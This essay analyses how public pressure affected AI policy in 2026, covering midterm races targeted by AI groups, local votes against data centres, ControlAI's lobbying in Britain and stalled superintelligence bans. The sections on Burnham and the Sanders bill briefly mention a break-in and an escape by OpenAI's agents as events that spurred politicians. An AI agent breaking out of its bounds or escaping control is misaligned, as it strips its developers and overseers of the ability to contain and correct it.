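The record would be very surprising if all ten races had been even, but not if the targets were already likely to lose. Forecasts from October suggest something in between. The Cook Political Report favoured Democrats in 220 House seats, two more than a majority (KJZZ, *These are the House races to watch in the 2026 midterm election*, 2026). One late update moved 19 seats towards Democrats and none towards Republicans (Stanton, *Map Shows Closest House Races as Cook Shifts 19 Seats Toward Democrats*, 2026). But two of the targets, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, were running in seats that El Cronista's *Trump’s biggest congressional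 threat* listed as toss-ups. If those two races were independent coin tosses, the chance of all ten targets losing was at most one in four.

But the races weren't independent, because a national swing moves them all in the same direction. That makes a clean sweep much more likely than the table suggests. Suppose a landslide and a milder year were equally likely, and each target had a 95% chance of losing in a landslide and a 65% chance in a milder year. Each target would still have an 80% chance of losing overall, but the chance of all ten losing would rise from 11% to 31%.

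Republicans Graham, Rogers, Susan Collins in Maine, Ashley Hinson in Iowa and Ken Paxton in Texas were on neither group's target list, and all five lost their Senate races. Most of the Republicans whom Public First was trying to elect lost too. This rough comparison suggests that being on a list made little difference, though a proper test would match each target with an untargeted candidate in a similar seat.

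The groups' campaigning was also a small part of what voters saw. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout in a district where the parties and their allies planned more than $12 million of advertising. Some targets had other problems too. Before the vote, Cook's House editor said attacks on Rob Bresnahan's stock trading seemed to be hurting him in Pennsylvania (UA.News' *Cook Political Report shifts 12 House races toward Democrats*).

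A Democratic wave can't explain Jimmy Gomez's defeat in California, because he is a Democrat. His race is the most worth studying, but it is only one race.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

On the same day, voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 44 wins out of 47 for More Perfect Union, which campaigns against the industry (*The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*). According to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, about half of the measures were in Ohio, and the measures ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval.

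These votes are the clearest case of the public changing AI policy, because the voters made the rules themselves and there is no need to guess what officials would have done without public pressure. But most of the places that voted were small. Slade and colleagues counted about 266,000 votes in all, or fewer than 6,000 per measure. Residents are also most likely to put a question on the ballot where many of their neighbours are already angry.

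It is much less clear whether the votes reduce catastrophic risk. Companies need data centres to train powerful models, so a shortage would slow them down, but a town that bans a data centre mostly moves it somewhere else. The Cato Institute, which opposes such bans, notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Moving the computers abroad could also make them harder for American inspectors to reach.

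A national moratorium would be harder to avoid, and Sanders has cited the local votes as a reason for one. But candidates who campaigned against data centres disagreed about what was wrong with them. Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026) quotes an *Atlantic* article that found some wanted the owners to pay for their own electricity, some wanted local approval and others wanted to end tax breaks. A company could meet all three demands without limiting which models it trains.

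The votes could still help indirectly, by persuading politicians that it is safe to oppose the industry. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. The industry's behaviour partly supports his view. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which observers took as a sign that the super PACs knew how unpopular AI had become (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

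Politicians may be overestimating how much the issue matters to voters. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had backed a federal moratorium, but they don't say how many such candidates lost. *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders*, an opinion piece in The Blaze (2026), cites a survey in which AI and data centres ranked 19th among issues. It adds that Democrats running for governor did better if they didn't support bans. This comparison is weak too, since Democrats in safer states may have felt less need to take a stand. Even if politicians are wrong about voters, their beliefs can matter as much to a campaigner as voters' actual views.

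### ControlAI and Burnham

In Britain, ControlAI's staff brief legislators individually on the risk of extinction from AI, and its online tools help constituents write to the same legislators. More than a hundred parliamentarians have signed its statement that superintelligence threatens national and global security and that the government should introduce binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

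A hundred public signatures are a real change in officials' positions, and the briefings are a plausible reason for it. Some signatories probably agreed already. ControlAI could help show how many by publishing what share of the officials it briefed signed, and how many signatories had spoken about the danger before.

The statement is milder than the group's full programme. ControlAI's *For Strategic Partners* lists steps that begin with governments publicly acknowledging the risk of extinction. Later steps include a legal prohibition on developing superintelligence, lasting until adequate security measures and international agreements are in place, and emergency shutdown controls for advanced systems.

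On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Campaigners may have influenced him, but the timing doesn't establish that. He spoke after the parliamentarians had signed and nine days after PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street, but also after the break-in by OpenAI's agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation, which any prime minister would have heard about even without ControlAI.

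Burnham's proposal also differs from what the parliamentarians had signed. They asked for binding rules, while he indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. ControlAI may have made his speech easier to give, since so many of his colleagues had already taken a position. Crediting ControlAI with more than that would require an account of what prompted the proposal from someone who worked on it.

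### Blocking a law and passing one

Public opposition has a better record of stopping AI policies than of creating them. After the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws in July 2025, Republicans tried to put it into the annual defence bill. 960 The Patriot's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* reports that they gave up that December after objections from both parties. Voters' dislike of the ban probably helped defeat it, but so did governors and senators with their own reasons to protect state powers.

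Trump's executive order that month then called for a task force to sue states over AI laws deemed too onerous (Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*). People who block a policy may therefore have to block it again elsewhere.

A federal law has to pass the House, usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and then needs the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. An opponent can stop it at any one of these steps. Leading the Future therefore benefits from the 41 winners it backed, even though most would have won anyway, because friendly legislators can weaken or delay a bill. The same process works against people who fear superintelligence. Keeping state laws in force helps them a little, but the limits they most want would require new laws.

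Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not passed. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI development and direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Sanders justified the bill by citing the companies' admissions and the agents' escape at OpenAI. Experts and insiders make the same arguments, though he presumably also thought voters were ready to hear them.

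ControlAI may have influenced the bill's contents. Reason reported that the bill would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and ControlAI's programme also calls for restrictions on "superintelligence precursors". The shared word hints at influence, but ControlAI and the bill's drafters could easily have taken it from the same experts. Congress would have to start again on the bill in January, when new members take their seats. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

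Congress hasn't required powerful AI models to be tested before release, although Trump's allies asked for this in May. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) noted in June that members of both parties agreed more rules were needed, but that their bills had stalled. The main federal law on catastrophic risk is still the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which passed with hardly any public pressure.

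States have done more. New York has the RAISE Act, and in September 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier. Both laws are mainly about transparency, and Anthropic, which supported several such laws, now says transparency alone is not enough. The protests and elections of 2026 came too late to have caused either law. The campaign for SB 1047 might have made Newsom more eager to sign something the following year, but SB 53 was also a milder bill, and that alone could explain why he signed it.

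Writing such laws doesn't seem to have hurt legislators. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, won seats in Congress. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his race in June after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

Winning over Republicans in Washington may now be harder. A federal law on AI will almost certainly need some of their votes in the Senate, and many more if Trump vetoes it. Public First spent millions supporting Republican candidates who were open to such a law, and most of them lost.
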